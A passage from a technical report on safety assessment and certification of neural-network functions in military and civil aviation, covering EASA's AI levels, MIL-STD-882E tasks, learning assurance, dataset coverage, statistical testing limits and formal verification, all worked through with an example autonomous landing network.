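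This is sensible, but experience at level D transfers only partly to level A. It can show which situations cause a network to make errors in service and how well monitoring detects those situations. Like Collins's cruise-level function, however, it does not show what should replace code reviews and structural coverage at the higher levels.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA's guidance covers the criticality of an application and also classifies it by the division of work between people and the AI. Level 1 covers assistance to a human, Level 2 covers teamwork, and Level 3 covers advanced automation. Mutuel shows that AMCOM uses a similar scale with the same six sublevels. The landing versions below are illustrations:

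| Level | Description | Possible version of the landing function |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Outlines vehicles on the operator's screen |
| 1B | Assistance with human decisions | Recommends a waveoff, which the operator can order or not |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Flies an approach that the operator has chosen and directs |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Shares the landing with the operator, and the two can revise the plan as they go |
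| 3A | Decisions and actions that a human can override | Decides whether to land, but the operator can reverse the decision |
| 3B | Decisions and actions that a human cannot override | Decides whether to land, and the operator has no way to intervene |

The AI level measures a function's autonomy rather than its danger. A 1A function that hides a vehicle from the operator could contribute to a death, while a 3B function that adjusts the cabin lighting might be harmless. EASA therefore needs one scale for autonomy and another for danger. More objectives apply at higher AI levels, and EASA slides from November 2025 mark individual objectives as applying from either Level 1 or Level 2 upwards.

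The example aircraft's landing function spans two levels. It is at 3A while the aircraft is high enough for the operator's commands to take effect, but in practice it is at 3B for a vehicle that appears when the aircraft is below 16 m. This matters to the Army developer because AMCOM expects to handle releases of systems from Level 1 up to 3A. An assessor who accepted the 3A label because the console has a waveoff button would overlook the part of the landing when the aircraft is too low for the command to take effect.

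A European developer would also find little settled guidance for this function. EASA's first regulatory proposal prepares for Levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Level 3 appears only in the proposed third issue of the Concept Paper, where EASA considers operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

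### Tasks that reveal little about a trained model

Using AI does not change the harm a function could cause or the control it has, so Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gap in the military method for determining severity, control category and index. Problems arise when the developer tries to carry out the tasks that the rating requires.

The services explain those tasks in a common guide, the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018). According to Nagy and Sivapragasam, the tasks at index 1 include code analysis with modified condition/decision coverage or an equivalent. As the earlier example of two small networks showed, a network can achieve full coverage and still land the aircraft on a truck whose engine is cold. Nagy and Sivapragasam concluded that it would probably be impossible to complete the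 full set of tasks for an AI function with a catastrophic hazard.

The developer of the landing function then has two poor choices. They can analyse the code that multiplies the weights and report the task as complete, although this gives little evidence of whether the network recognises trucks. Or they can admit that no useful analysis of the trained model is possible, in which case the programme has to record a High risk. A candid developer could therefore get a worse rating than one who treated the task as paperwork.

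Moving from an index of 1 to 2 also means something different for a trained model than for conventional software. It removes only code analysis, which is probably the least informative of the tasks for a trained model. If the developer reaches an index of 2 by adding safeguards, the aircraft may well be safer, and the assessor still learns almost as much about the network. For conventional software, dropping code analysis would remove valuable evidence.

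In the slides that accompany the Navy paper, *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021), the presenters ask what it would mean to analyse the architecture, design or code of a neural network that even its developer barely understands. They describe safety engineers who know that no set of tasks is available for AI, soldiers and sailors who assume the system is safe, and a programme manager who accepts the risk under pressure to deliver. These are the presenters' own characterisations rather than survey results.

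### The Navy proposals and later task lists

Nagy and Sivapragasam developed their proposals on a fictional system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages to one person. A neural network recognises the recipient, and giving a package to anyone else counts as a catastrophic mishap. They recommend adding three columns to the functional hazard analysis, the table in which engineers rate each function:

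- The first records whether the function counts as an "AI type". It scores one point if developers build the algorithm from approximations, such as simulations, and another if they build it from a sample of all the cases it could meet. One point is enough.
- Another asks whether conventional code could do the job.
- The last asks the developer to justify the function's autonomy, by documenting whether a person or conventional technology could check it. If not, the developer must describe its weaknesses, such as its expected success rate, and say whether independent reviewers will examine the data.

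The landing network would score one point for its sample of photographs and a second if the developer also used simulated ones. The definition also covers some ordinary software, such as a table of crosswind limits that engineers fitted to a few test flights. That may be acceptable for a screening question, since a second check of a simple table takes little effort.

The other proposals concern the subsystem hazard analysis, which examines the function in more detail. Engineers would ask what happens if an input is corrupted, whether the training data include such cases, and whether the developer can obtain enough realistic examples. They would also ask where the data come from and how well they match conditions in service. These questions could reveal that the landing network's training data include no half-transmitted images or frozen sideslip readings.

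These questions would make important omissions harder to overlook, but they set no threshold for an acceptable answer. An assessor would still have to judge, for instance, whether the 15,000 training samples in one of the paper's examples were enough. The fictional system was also unfinished, so the proposals had not yet been used in a complete development, let alone a real approval.

Nagy went further in March 2022 with a list for the same Navy office. Green reports that its fourteen tasks cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing, and that the required degree of confidence determines which apply. This list is the closest match to the missing task set, but each task again consists of questions or considerations for the developer, and the list is guidance rather than part of MIL-STD-882E. Green adds that the 2021 draft of 882F was to include a separate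 criticality matrix and index for AI, but that both were still under development. In November 2025, the Department of Defense web page on system safety listed 882E, a 2010 software safety handbook and a NATO guide among its resources, but no set of AI tasks.

Without an established standard, contractors have begun to develop their own methods. In *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, Devoid and Middendorf describe the method used by their company, A-P-T Research. Engineers first set the level of rigour, which determines how deeply they examine the AI component's place in the system, its operating domain, its data and the model. Devoid and Middendorf argue that ordinary software safety work misses hazards from these sources, partly because software engineers may lack the training to judge a dataset. The paper does not explain how to set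 the level or what each level requires, so another company could not reproduce the rating from it.

Mutuel shows that AMCOM's revision of its Regulation 385-17 affects several parts of the safety process, including the criteria for severity and control authority, the level of rigour itself, the hazard analyses, the assessment of defects, and how software's contribution is included in the risk of the whole system. AMCOM also plans to give credit for civil standards, which could spare a developer from producing two sets of evidence. No revised text appears to be public, so it is not yet clear whether AMCOM will specify tasks for trained models or leave them to each programme.

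### Relying on human supervision to lower the rating

Nagy and Sivapragasam think that, until better techniques exist, the most effective approach is to make AI functions less safety-significant by reducing either the possible harm or the software's control. This is good advice if it leads to a simpler function or an effective independent safeguard, but weaker if the developer achieves the reduction mainly by writing a human supervisor into the design.

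Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers should eliminate a hazard if they can, and otherwise reduce it by changing the design, adding engineered protection or installing warning devices. Procedures, training, signs and protective equipment come last, and programmes should avoid relying on these alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. An instruction to watch the landing area is a procedure, whereas a lock that prevents landing without the operator's approval is an engineered device, though its effectiveness is still limited by the operator's judgement.

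The operator's judgement may not be independent of the network. If the operator looks at the same camera image, snow may hide the truck from both. If the screen also shows the network's answer, the operator may simply agree with it. EASA warned in 2026 that operators may trust a system's output too much or too little.

Suppose the network misses 1 vehicle in 200 and an attentive operator notices nine out of ten of the vehicles it misses, so together they miss 1 in 2,000. After hundreds of uneventful landings, the operator notices only one in five, and the combined miss rate rises to 1 in 250. The control category would be the same in both cases unless someone reassessed it. A more accurate network could make the supervision worse, because it would give the operator fewer reasons to stay alert.

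The assessor should therefore ask for evidence that the supervision works before giving credit for it. Operators could take part in simulated landings with a realistic link delay and a long run of empty landing areas before a truck appears. If many of them approve the landing despite the truck, the function belongs in a more demanding category.

The rating also needs review when the working arrangements change. MIL-STD-882E calls for a review of the control categories when older software becomes part of a larger group of systems. If an Army unit later had one operator supervise four landing aircraft, the original rating would lose much of its basis even though the software was unchanged.

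## Assuring the data and the training process

Engineers cannot trace a network's weights to its requirements, so regulators have proposed controlling how developers make the network. EASA calls this learning assurance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA defines it as all the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It must also generalise (perform well on inputs that were not in the training data) and be robust (behave as intended when an input varies slightly).

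In an early paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA argued that assurance should shift to the correctness and completeness of the data and to the learning itself, because the system's behaviour comes from data. EASA saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that training on a sample would carry over to operational data outside that sample.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, working down the left side from requirements to code and up the right side from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. Learning assurance adds a second V for the trained component, making a W. The developer of the landing network works down from requirements to data and training, then up to check the trained network. They then work down again to put it on the aircraft's computer, and up to check it there.

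### Operating conditions and data requirements

The developer first sets requirements for the trained component, such as reporting "blocked" for at least 99.5% of vehicles. The developer also describes the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work. For the landing network, these would include light, weather, the state of the surface and the objects that might be present.

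*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), suggests checking the requirements against the conditions listed in the domain. Every requirement should refer to at least one condition, and every condition should appear in at least one requirement. If the domain includes the state of the surface but no requirement mentions it, the engineers have either forgotten a requirement or listed a condition that does not matter. The report also recommends exploring the domain as systematically as in a hazard analysis. For example, the domain and the data should both include the combination of high sideslip and light wind on the ground from the STPA scenario.

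The next step is to write requirements for the data. Agogino and colleagues regard data as examples of the required behaviour, so they apply the standards for good requirements to them:

| Property | Meaning | Landing dataset that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | The proportions match those in operation | Only summer images, although the aircraft flies all year |
| Relevant | The data suit the function and its environment | Trucks photographed from the roadside |
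| Complete | The data cover the valid combinations of conditions | No trucks on snow |
| Accurate | Values and labels are close to the truth | A truck labelled "clear" |
| Balanced | Each answer appears about equally often | 19,000 "clear" images and 1,000 "blocked" |

A dataset cannot always have all these properties. If a vehicle is on the landing area in 1 approach out of 1,000, a representative dataset will contain almost no vehicles, and a network that always outputs "clear" will be right 99.9% of the time. A balanced dataset avoids this problem but greatly exaggerates how common vehicles are. Agogino and colleagues consider this deliberate bias desirable when a network sorts inputs into categories. The developer should therefore state which properties each dataset needs and report the error rates for "clear" and "blocked" separately.

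### Collecting, labelling and separating the data

EASA wants the developer to document the path from raw data to the finished model, so that an engineer can trace a strange error to the images and the training run behind it. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that this documentation lets the developer show that the delivered model matches a known dataset and training setup.

Label errors can make a strict requirement impossible to check. Suppose 1% of the test images labelled "blocked" actually show an empty landing area. A perfect network would classify those images as "clear" and appear to miss 1% of vehicles, twice the 0.5% that the requirement allows. The labels therefore must be much more accurate than the network.

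A developer might use another AI model to label the images. EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may not need qualification (formal evidence that it is dependable enough for its task) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The tool might be exempt if people checked every image without seeing the tool's label, but if they checked only a sample, the developer would probably have to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

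The developer then divides the images into three sets. The training set determines the weights. The developer uses the validation set to choose between versions and settings, such as the number of layers, and the test set to measure the result. The training process must not have access to the test set. In aviation standards, "validation" instead means checking that the requirements are correct and complete.

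The training and test sets can have no files in common and still not be independent. If a camera records 20 frames per second and the developer assigns frames at random, almost every test image will have a near copy in the training set, and the network could do well by memorizing those copies. Assigning each flight as a whole to one set reduces this problem, and keeping some landing sites only for testing makes the test harder and more informative.

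### A completeness check for the landing network

Suppose the developer has 20,000 images and describes each one with four variables:

- Light: day, dusk or night
- Surface: dry, wet or snow-covered
- Weather: clear, rain or fog
- Landing area: empty, car or truck

There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Nine of them have rain falling on a dry surface, which cannot last more than a moment, so the developer excludes them and records the reason. That leaves 72. The developer counts a combination as covered if at least 50 images show it.

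The figures below are invented but plausible for a site with mild winters and mostly daytime flights. A 3 means the images cover the empty area, the car and the truck. A 2 means they cover the empty area and the car, a 1 means they cover only the empty area, and a 0 means they cover none of the three.

| Surface and weather | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, clear | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dry, fog | 3 | 1 | 1 |
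| Wet, clear | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Wet, rain | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Wet, fog | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Snow, clear | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Snow, rain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow, fog | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The dataset covers 37 of the 72 combinations. It does not adequately cover trucks on snow in any light or weather. A developer who checked one variable at a time would not notice the gaps, because the images include every kind of light, surface, weather and object. Adding another 20,000 images from clear summer days would not fill any of them.

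The gaps could also lead the network to learn a false association. If every snow image taken at dusk or at night shows an empty landing area, the network could learn to classify a pale surface in poor light as clear. A test set from the same collection would not reveal this. Under statistical theory, test data should be independent of the training data but have the same distribution, so such a test set is likely to have the same gaps.

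The developer can fill some gaps by parking trucks on a snowy landing area and flying over them at different times of day. They can also add simulated images, but then need evidence that the network responds to simulated snow as it does to real snow. Another option is to narrow the operational design domain:

| Conditions in which the aircraft may land | Valid combinations | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
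| All of the above | 72 | 35 |
| No snow | 45 | 14 |
| No snow or fog | 27 | 4 |
| No snow, fog or night | 18 | 1 |

One or two more flights could cover the last missing combination, a truck on a wet surface in rain at dusk. The developer could instead exclude it from the operating domain, but that helps only if something reliably prevents the aircraft from landing in those conditions. If the developer argues that a gap does not matter because the network performs well in similar conditions, they need evidence that the conditions are similar for the network as well as for a person.

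Agogino and colleagues describe a further check on the dataset. For each condition in a formally written requirement, the dataset must contain an example in which that condition alone determines the outcome. If the network must report "blocked" when a vehicle or a person is on the landing area, the dataset needs an example of a vehicle without a person and one of a person without a vehicle. A dataset in which every person is standing beside a truck would fail because it never shows a person without a vehicle.

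Neither check can find a condition that nobody listed. Agogino and colleagues point out that completeness in this sense assumes the developer has identified all the relevant characteristics. The table does not include the truck's colour, for example, although a white truck may be much harder to see on snow. The developer cannot add every variable they can think of, because ten variables with three values each would give 59,049 combinations. They have to decide which variables matter, and a reviewer should ask for their reasons.

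### Training and moving the network to the aircraft

Before training, the developer chooses the network's structure, the training algorithm, the loss function and the rule for deciding when training is complete. EASA expects the developer to identify the hardware and software used for training. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the developer must also qualify this hardware and software if they want credit for the claim that the training process reliably produces a safe model. EASA would prefer developers to rely on that claim as little as possible and focus the evidence on the frozen model that will fly.

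After training, the developer estimates the generalisation gap as the difference between the network's performance on the training set and on the test set. If the network misses 0.1% of vehicles in training images and 0.4% in test images, the gap is 0.3 percentage points. A large gap suggests the network has memorised details of the training images. EASA's objective LM-04 calls for quantifiable bounds on generalisation, and its research project MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) studied practical ways to provide them.

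The developer then converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer, perhaps removing unused units and rounding the weights. Under objective LM-06, they must document these changes and show that the network's behaviour has not become worse. If the output for a partly hidden truck falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer changes from "blocked" to "clear", but the overall error rate can stay the same, so it is worth comparing the two versions image by image. If the converted network does not perform well enough, the developer has to return to an earlier step.

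### What EASA's proposed rules would require

The guidance described so far is not binding, but EASA is basing rules on it, and NPA 2025-07 is the first proposal. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explained that organisations would have to define an operational domain for each AI system and ensure that the training, validation and test data represent it accurately. The proposal would also require traceable data, independent datasets, quality controls and, where necessary, labelling. Organisations would also have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep records for investigators.

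The proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system could be, and would not allow the system to learn during operation. Any new version would have to go through a controlled change process.

Article 108 of the EU's AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA wrote the proposal in response to the Act's requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller links EASA's ethics objectives to that section's articles on risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Learning assurance corresponds most closely to the article on data governance, which requires developers to examine data for biases that could affect people's health and safety. For the landing network, such a bias might be a shortage of images of people in dark clothing.

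EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742 Issue 1* divides the work into a general framework, methods and guidance for complying with it, and changes to the rules for particular domains. EASA intends to amend the regulations for uncrewed aircraft, among others. Until it proposes those changes, the developer of the landing aircraft can plan from the general specifications but cannot be sure how they will apply.

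The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could appear to give AI even limited operational authority. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand how they process inputs and reach decisions. It also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and worries that a system outside its operating domain might produce a made-up answer without alerting the user.

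Taken literally, the objection to black boxes would rule out the landing network, because nobody can trace how it gets from pixels to an answer. EASA is more flexible, asking for explanations that suit the user and the situation, and expecting additional safety measures where the model cannot be fully understood. The association's demand for equal standards is harder to meet than it sounds, because the usual evidence of compliance provides little information about a trained model.

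The association also wants manufacturers to use pilots' operational data only with the pilots' collective consent and under an agreement that compensates them. Airlines' recorded flights are an obvious source of images in unusual conditions, so a dispute over consent could leave gaps in the data that affect safety.

### The draft industry standard and NASA's evidence list

The draft standard ARP6983 / ED-324 also follows a W-shaped cycle. It starts with the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. This boundary is useful because the code that crops the camera image could cut out a truck before the network receives the image. The cycle then covers the constituent's requirements and architecture, data management, model design, validation and verification. After that, developers return to the existing standards for software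 and hardware.

SAE International and EUROCAE limit the first issue of their standard to supervised learning with models that do not change in use. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic management, but only when the functional hazard assessment gives design assurance level C or lower. It also leaves out information security and human factors, which separate subgroups are studying. A developer could therefore satisfy every objective without showing that an attacker cannot alter the training images or that the remote operator understands the network's output.

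Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will recognise the standard only if it continues to cover both aircraft and air traffic management, keeps its full technical scope, and reflects a wide range of industry practice. EASA is also concerned that the standard may arrive too late to support the new rules. Because AMCOM plans to give credit for civil standards, decisions about the standard could also affect Army developers.

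While the draft standard describes a development process, Agogino and colleagues list the evidence that such a process should produce. They focus mainly on networks that developers train offline through supervised learning and then freeze. Their minimum list covers:

- the requirements, including the intended function, the safety constraints and the operating environment
- the choice of algorithm and the model's design, complexity and performance
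- the performance achieved during development, at the end of development and after conversion to run on the aircraft
- the details of the conversion
- the integration of the model into its component and then into the larger system
- the verification and validation of each of these

The NASA team counts a document as evidence only if it comes with a statement of fact that someone can check. For example, a report titled "Data quality review" could count if it stated that two reviewers independently labelled every test image and disagreed on 0.3% of them, but the title alone would not be enough. The list does not establish how much evidence is sufficient for a given level of criticality, which the team left for a later revision.

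### Whether a good process makes a safe product

A developer can follow every step carefully and still produce a dangerous network. Networks P and Q from the earlier example could come from two training runs with the same data, structure and procedure. Their records would look almost identical, but only Q would let the aircraft land on a truck with a cold engine. For this reason, the FAA wants the finished network to get more attention than the draft standard gives it. Agogino and colleagues add that a model's performance figures are hard to relate to safety objectives, so a network that meets its performance target may still not be safe enough.

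SAE International and EUROCAE defend their approach as a balanced set of safeguards. Developers must still assess hazards and set requirements for the whole system, and they face stricter objectives as the possible harm increases. The limits on criticality and learning methods keep an immature process away from the most dangerous functions. The drafters also regard a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or neither, so a good development record would not excuse a model that fails its requirements.

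Tests of the finished network also depend on process evidence. A result of 99.5% means little unless the test images are correctly labelled, independent of the training images and typical of the conditions in service. An assessor has to check this by examining how the developer collected and handled the data, because examining the network cannot establish any of it. For P and Q, a data requirement that covered cold engines would have led to a test that Q fails.

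This is a convincing case for requiring process evidence, but not for relying on it alone. Authorities trust the process in DO-178C partly because they have long experience of the software it produces. No comparable service record shows that teams who follow learning assurance build networks with fewer dangerous errors. The two sides also disagree less than it first appears, because EASA's version includes tests of the frozen model and the FAA's list of desired characteristics includes the completeness of the data. It remains unsettled how much a strong process should count when test results leave room for doubt, but the level C limit suggests the drafters would not yet give it much weight.

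### Reinforcement learning and large pretrained models

Learning assurance fits reinforcement learning less well. The network generates its own experience by acting in a simulator, so the developer does not start with a fixed set of labelled examples. The situations the network encounters change as its behaviour changes. A landing network that learned early in training to abort every crosswind landing would gain almost no experience of completing one, even if the simulator could produce every kind of wind.

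The developer would need requirements for the simulator and the reward instead of many of the data requirements, and would have to record which situations the network encountered. The steps after training would need less change, since a frozen network needs the same checks however the developer trained it. SAE International and EUROCAE have deferred reinforcement learning to the second issue of their standard. EASA covers it in the proposed third issue of its Concept Paper, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will initially accept only offline supervised learning. The networks that flew the XQ-58A would therefore fall outside both the first issue of the standard and EASA's initial limits.

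Large pretrained models create a different problem. The developer of the landing network might start with a network that another company has trained on millions of images from the Internet, then continue training it on landing images. This approach, called transfer learning, can greatly reduce training time. But the developer may not know where the original images came from, who labelled them or what else the network learned from them. If the test images include public photographs, the network may already have been trained on them.

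Aviación al Día reported that EASA's proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, so its scope is wider than the draft standard's, but this does not give the developer access to another company's records. The developer could ask the supplier for those records, or treat the pretrained weights as an arbitrary starting point and claim no credit for how the supplier produced them. In the second case, the argument would have to rest on the developer's own data, new test images that the supplier could not have used, and protection provided by the surrounding system. That may be feasible for a small image network, but it is much harder for a language model that answers open-ended questions, because the developer cannot easily list the conditions that the data should cover.

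## Testing and formally verifying the trained component

The developer can estimate how often the finished network will be wrong by running it on many cases and counting its errors. Even good records of the data and training do not provide this estimate. Testing can exercise the network's whole function, but only on a sample of cases. The developer can also try to prove mathematically that the network gives an acceptable answer for every input within stated limits, provided that someone can define "acceptable" precisely.

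### What failure-free trials can show

Suppose the example aircraft completes n trial landings without a dangerous failure. If the landings are independent and each has a probability p of failure, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ is then close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05.

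| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 100 | 299 |
| At most 1 failure in 200 | 598 |
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| At most 1 failure in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

After 2,995 landings without a failure, the developer can claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. An aircraft with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing that many landings without a failure. The true rate may be much lower. If one landing fails, the developer needs about 4,740 landings in total to make the same claim.

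If the requirement is at most one failure in a billion flight hours, testing alone would take too long to show that a system meets it. Assuming failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), so 95% confidence requires T ≈ 3/λ, or about 3 billion failure-free hours. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 342,000 years to log these hours, and a fleet of 1,000 would take 342 years. This limit applies to any kind of software. For conventional software, authorities also rely on reviews and traceability, but these reveal little about a trained network.

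A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass for a network that barely meets its requirement. The landing network may miss at most 1 vehicle in 200, which takes 598 failure-free trials to demonstrate. A network that misses exactly 1 in 200 would pass only 5% of the time, and one that is ten times better would pass about 74% of the time. The developer therefore has to aim for a miss rate well below the required limit or plan a larger test that allows a few misses.

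### What breaks the calculation

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the test conditions match those in service, and that the system does not change.

Trials are often less independent than they look. If the camera takes 600 pictures of one parked truck during an approach, they count as something much closer to one trial than to 600. Landing 3,000 times at one site in the same week has a similar problem, because anything about that site that makes the network's task easier does so on every landing.

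The trial conditions matter even more. If one landing in five will be on snow and none of the trials were, the trials provide no evidence about a fifth of the operation, and the overall failure rate could be as high as 20% despite 2,995 failure-free landings. The trials must also include whatever could cause the failure. If a vehicle is on the landing area in 1 approach out of 1,000, only about three of those landings would involve one.

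In the Naval Postgraduate School report *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) argue that performance in real scenarios is necessarily lower than test estimates, because any dataset is a limited picture of the world. "Necessarily" is too strong, since a test set full of unusually hard cases can make a network look worse than it is, but developers probably overestimate performance more often than they underestimate it. Kroll and Berzins also ask whether an adversary could cause the loss of performance. A failure rate from randomly chosen trials is a poor guide to performance if an adversary can choose the conditions.

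A change to the system restarts the count. If the network misses a truck on landing 2,000 and the developer retrains it, the next 995 clean landings test a different network and cannot be added to the earlier ones. The developer may have good reasons to think the new version is at least as safe, but those reasons do not come from the formula.

### Simulation and its validation

In a simulator, the developer can put trucks in front of the aircraft without risking a driver. Simulation is also fast. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, could complete 3 billion flight hours in about four months. This would give a very precise failure rate, but only for the simulated aircraft in the simulated world. More runs reduce the statistical uncertainty but don't correct inaccuracies in the simulation, such as unrealistic snow.

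The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires test strategies to include simulation for infrequent and dangerous conditions. Testers must validate the simulation, paying particular attention to how faithfully it represents the system's performance and environment. They must also track the versions of its hardware and software.

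For the landing network, the developer could fly 300 approaches towards a parked truck, recreate each one in the simulator and compare the network's outputs approach by approach. Suppose the network misses the truck six times in flight and six times in simulation, but only one of the misses occurs on the same approach in both. The simulator is then mostly producing errors for different reasons, even though the miss rates match. It might make dusk too dark, which adds misses, and make snow obscure the truck too little, which removes them. Comparing only the totals would not reveal these faults.

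Even a good match between the simulator and flight data applies only to conditions that someone has flown. The developer most needs the simulator for conditions too rare or dangerous to fly, where there is little data to check it against. Validating parts of the simulation separately, such as the camera's response to glare, can reduce this problem, but some extrapolation will remain.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, recommends investing in synthetic data and digital twins (simulations of particular real systems). These would supply examples where real data are scarce or hard to collect. If a developer uses the same simulator for training and testing, however, the network may learn to recognise how the simulator draws trucks, for example. Good results in simulated tests may then not show that it can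 recognise real trucks.

### Getting more from fewer trials

The hazard analysis can show which trials are most useful. The STPA identified failure to wave off when a vehicle is on the landing area as an unsafe control action, so the developer can stage that situation in every trial. If 598 such trials produce no misses, the network misses at most 1 vehicle in 200. If a vehicle is present on 1 approach in 1,000, the chance that a miss leads to a landing on an occupied area is then at most 5 in a million per approach. Supporting the same figure directly would take about 600,000 ordinary landings. This reduction in trials depends on knowing how often vehicles appear, and on staging trials with the kinds of vehicle and weather that occur in service.

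Importance sampling applies this idea to simulation. The developer makes rare, dangerous conditions common in the simulator, then corrects for this by giving each failure a smaller weight. For example, suppose a truck stands on snow at dusk in 1 in 10,000 real approaches. The developer simulates 10,000 approaches and puts such a truck in half of them, so each failure in that condition gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 40 of these approaches end in failure, the estimated failure rate from this cause is 40 × 0.0002/10,000, or 8 in 10 million approaches. At that rate, ordinary sampling would produce one such failure every 1.25 million approaches on average.

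Even if none of the other 5,000 simulated approaches fails, the upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary conditions is about 3/5,000, which is hundreds of times higher than the estimate for the snowy truck. Importance sampling gives a good estimate of a danger the developer already knows about, but it does not rule out dangers elsewhere.

Testers can also search for failures deliberately. DoD Manual 5000.101 names several techniques:

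- Fuzz testing feeds the system random and unexpected inputs, such as half-transmitted images.
- Differential testing gives the same inputs to similar systems and investigates any disagreement.
- Combinatorial testing systematically covers the interactions between conditions. For four conditions with three values each, nine well-chosen tests can include every pair of values. These nine would include only a third of the combinations of any three conditions, so they could easily leave out a truck on snow at dusk.

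Optimisation programs go further by changing an image step by step in whatever direction makes the network's answer worse. This kind of search is good for finding faults to correct. The number of failures it finds is not a failure rate, because the test cases are not a sample of normal operation. A search that finds no failures also does not show that none exist.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 60 problems from an annual competition for neural network verification tools. Some of the problems contain failures that standard searches have trouble finding. A deliberately simple tool that relied on a standard search found none of these failures, while the most successful tool found 45. The networks were artificial, so the results do not show how often ordinary networks have failures this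 hard to find.

### Proving a property for every input in a region

A formal property consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. Network P from the earlier example takes a daylight signal x₁ and an infrared signal x₂, and the software reports "blocked" if its output y is greater than 0.5. One useful property is:

If 0.9 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, then y > 0.5.

This means a strong daylight signal is enough for "blocked", whatever the infrared camera shows. A program called a solver looks for a counterexample, an input that meets the first condition and breaks the second. If the solver shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

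A quick way to start is to work out the range of each hidden unit:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 0.5) is between 0.4 and 0.5.
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5) is between 0 and 0.5.
- h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) is between 0 and 0.5.

Since y = 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 2h₃, y is at least 0.8 + 0 − 1 = −0.2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y exceeds 0.5. It combines the smallest h₂ with the largest h₃, but h₃ can be large only when x₂ is large, which makes h₂ large too.

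The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases:

- If h₃ is zero, y = 2h₁ + 2h₂, which is at least 0.8.
- If h₃ is above zero, x₁ + x₂ is more than 1.5. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ must be more than 0.5, so h₂ is above zero as well. Then h₃ = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5, and substituting this into the formula gives y = 1.

So y is at least 0.8 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region, and the property holds. The property is false for network Q, and the solver would return a counterexample such as the truck with a cold engine, where x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and y = 0.25. The two tests missed this fault despite complete code coverage.

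Splitting requires much more computation in larger networks. Each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have as many as 2³⁰⁰. Modern tools first calculate bounds that account for the links between units, which often shows that a unit stays on or stays off throughout the region. They then split only units that could still switch. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools combine both steps and run them on graphics processors.

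### ACAS Xu and larger networks

The best-known case is ACAS Xu, the version of the collision avoidance system ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. The benchmark consists of 45 small neural networks, each with 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of the two aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One property to verify is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

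Katz and colleagues published ten such properties in 2017 with a solver called Reluplex. Checking four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each gives 186 problems. Ladner and colleagues report that the original running times ranged from seconds to days and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

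A counterexample may mean only that the engineers wrote a property stricter than safety requires, not that the network is dangerous. Either way, they have an exact input to examine, which is more useful than knowing that an average error rate is slightly too high.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 16 sets of problems in the competition's main track, and there were 24 in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in that track (94%). Researchers chose the problems partly to suit the tools, so a developer should not expect the same success rate on a new network.

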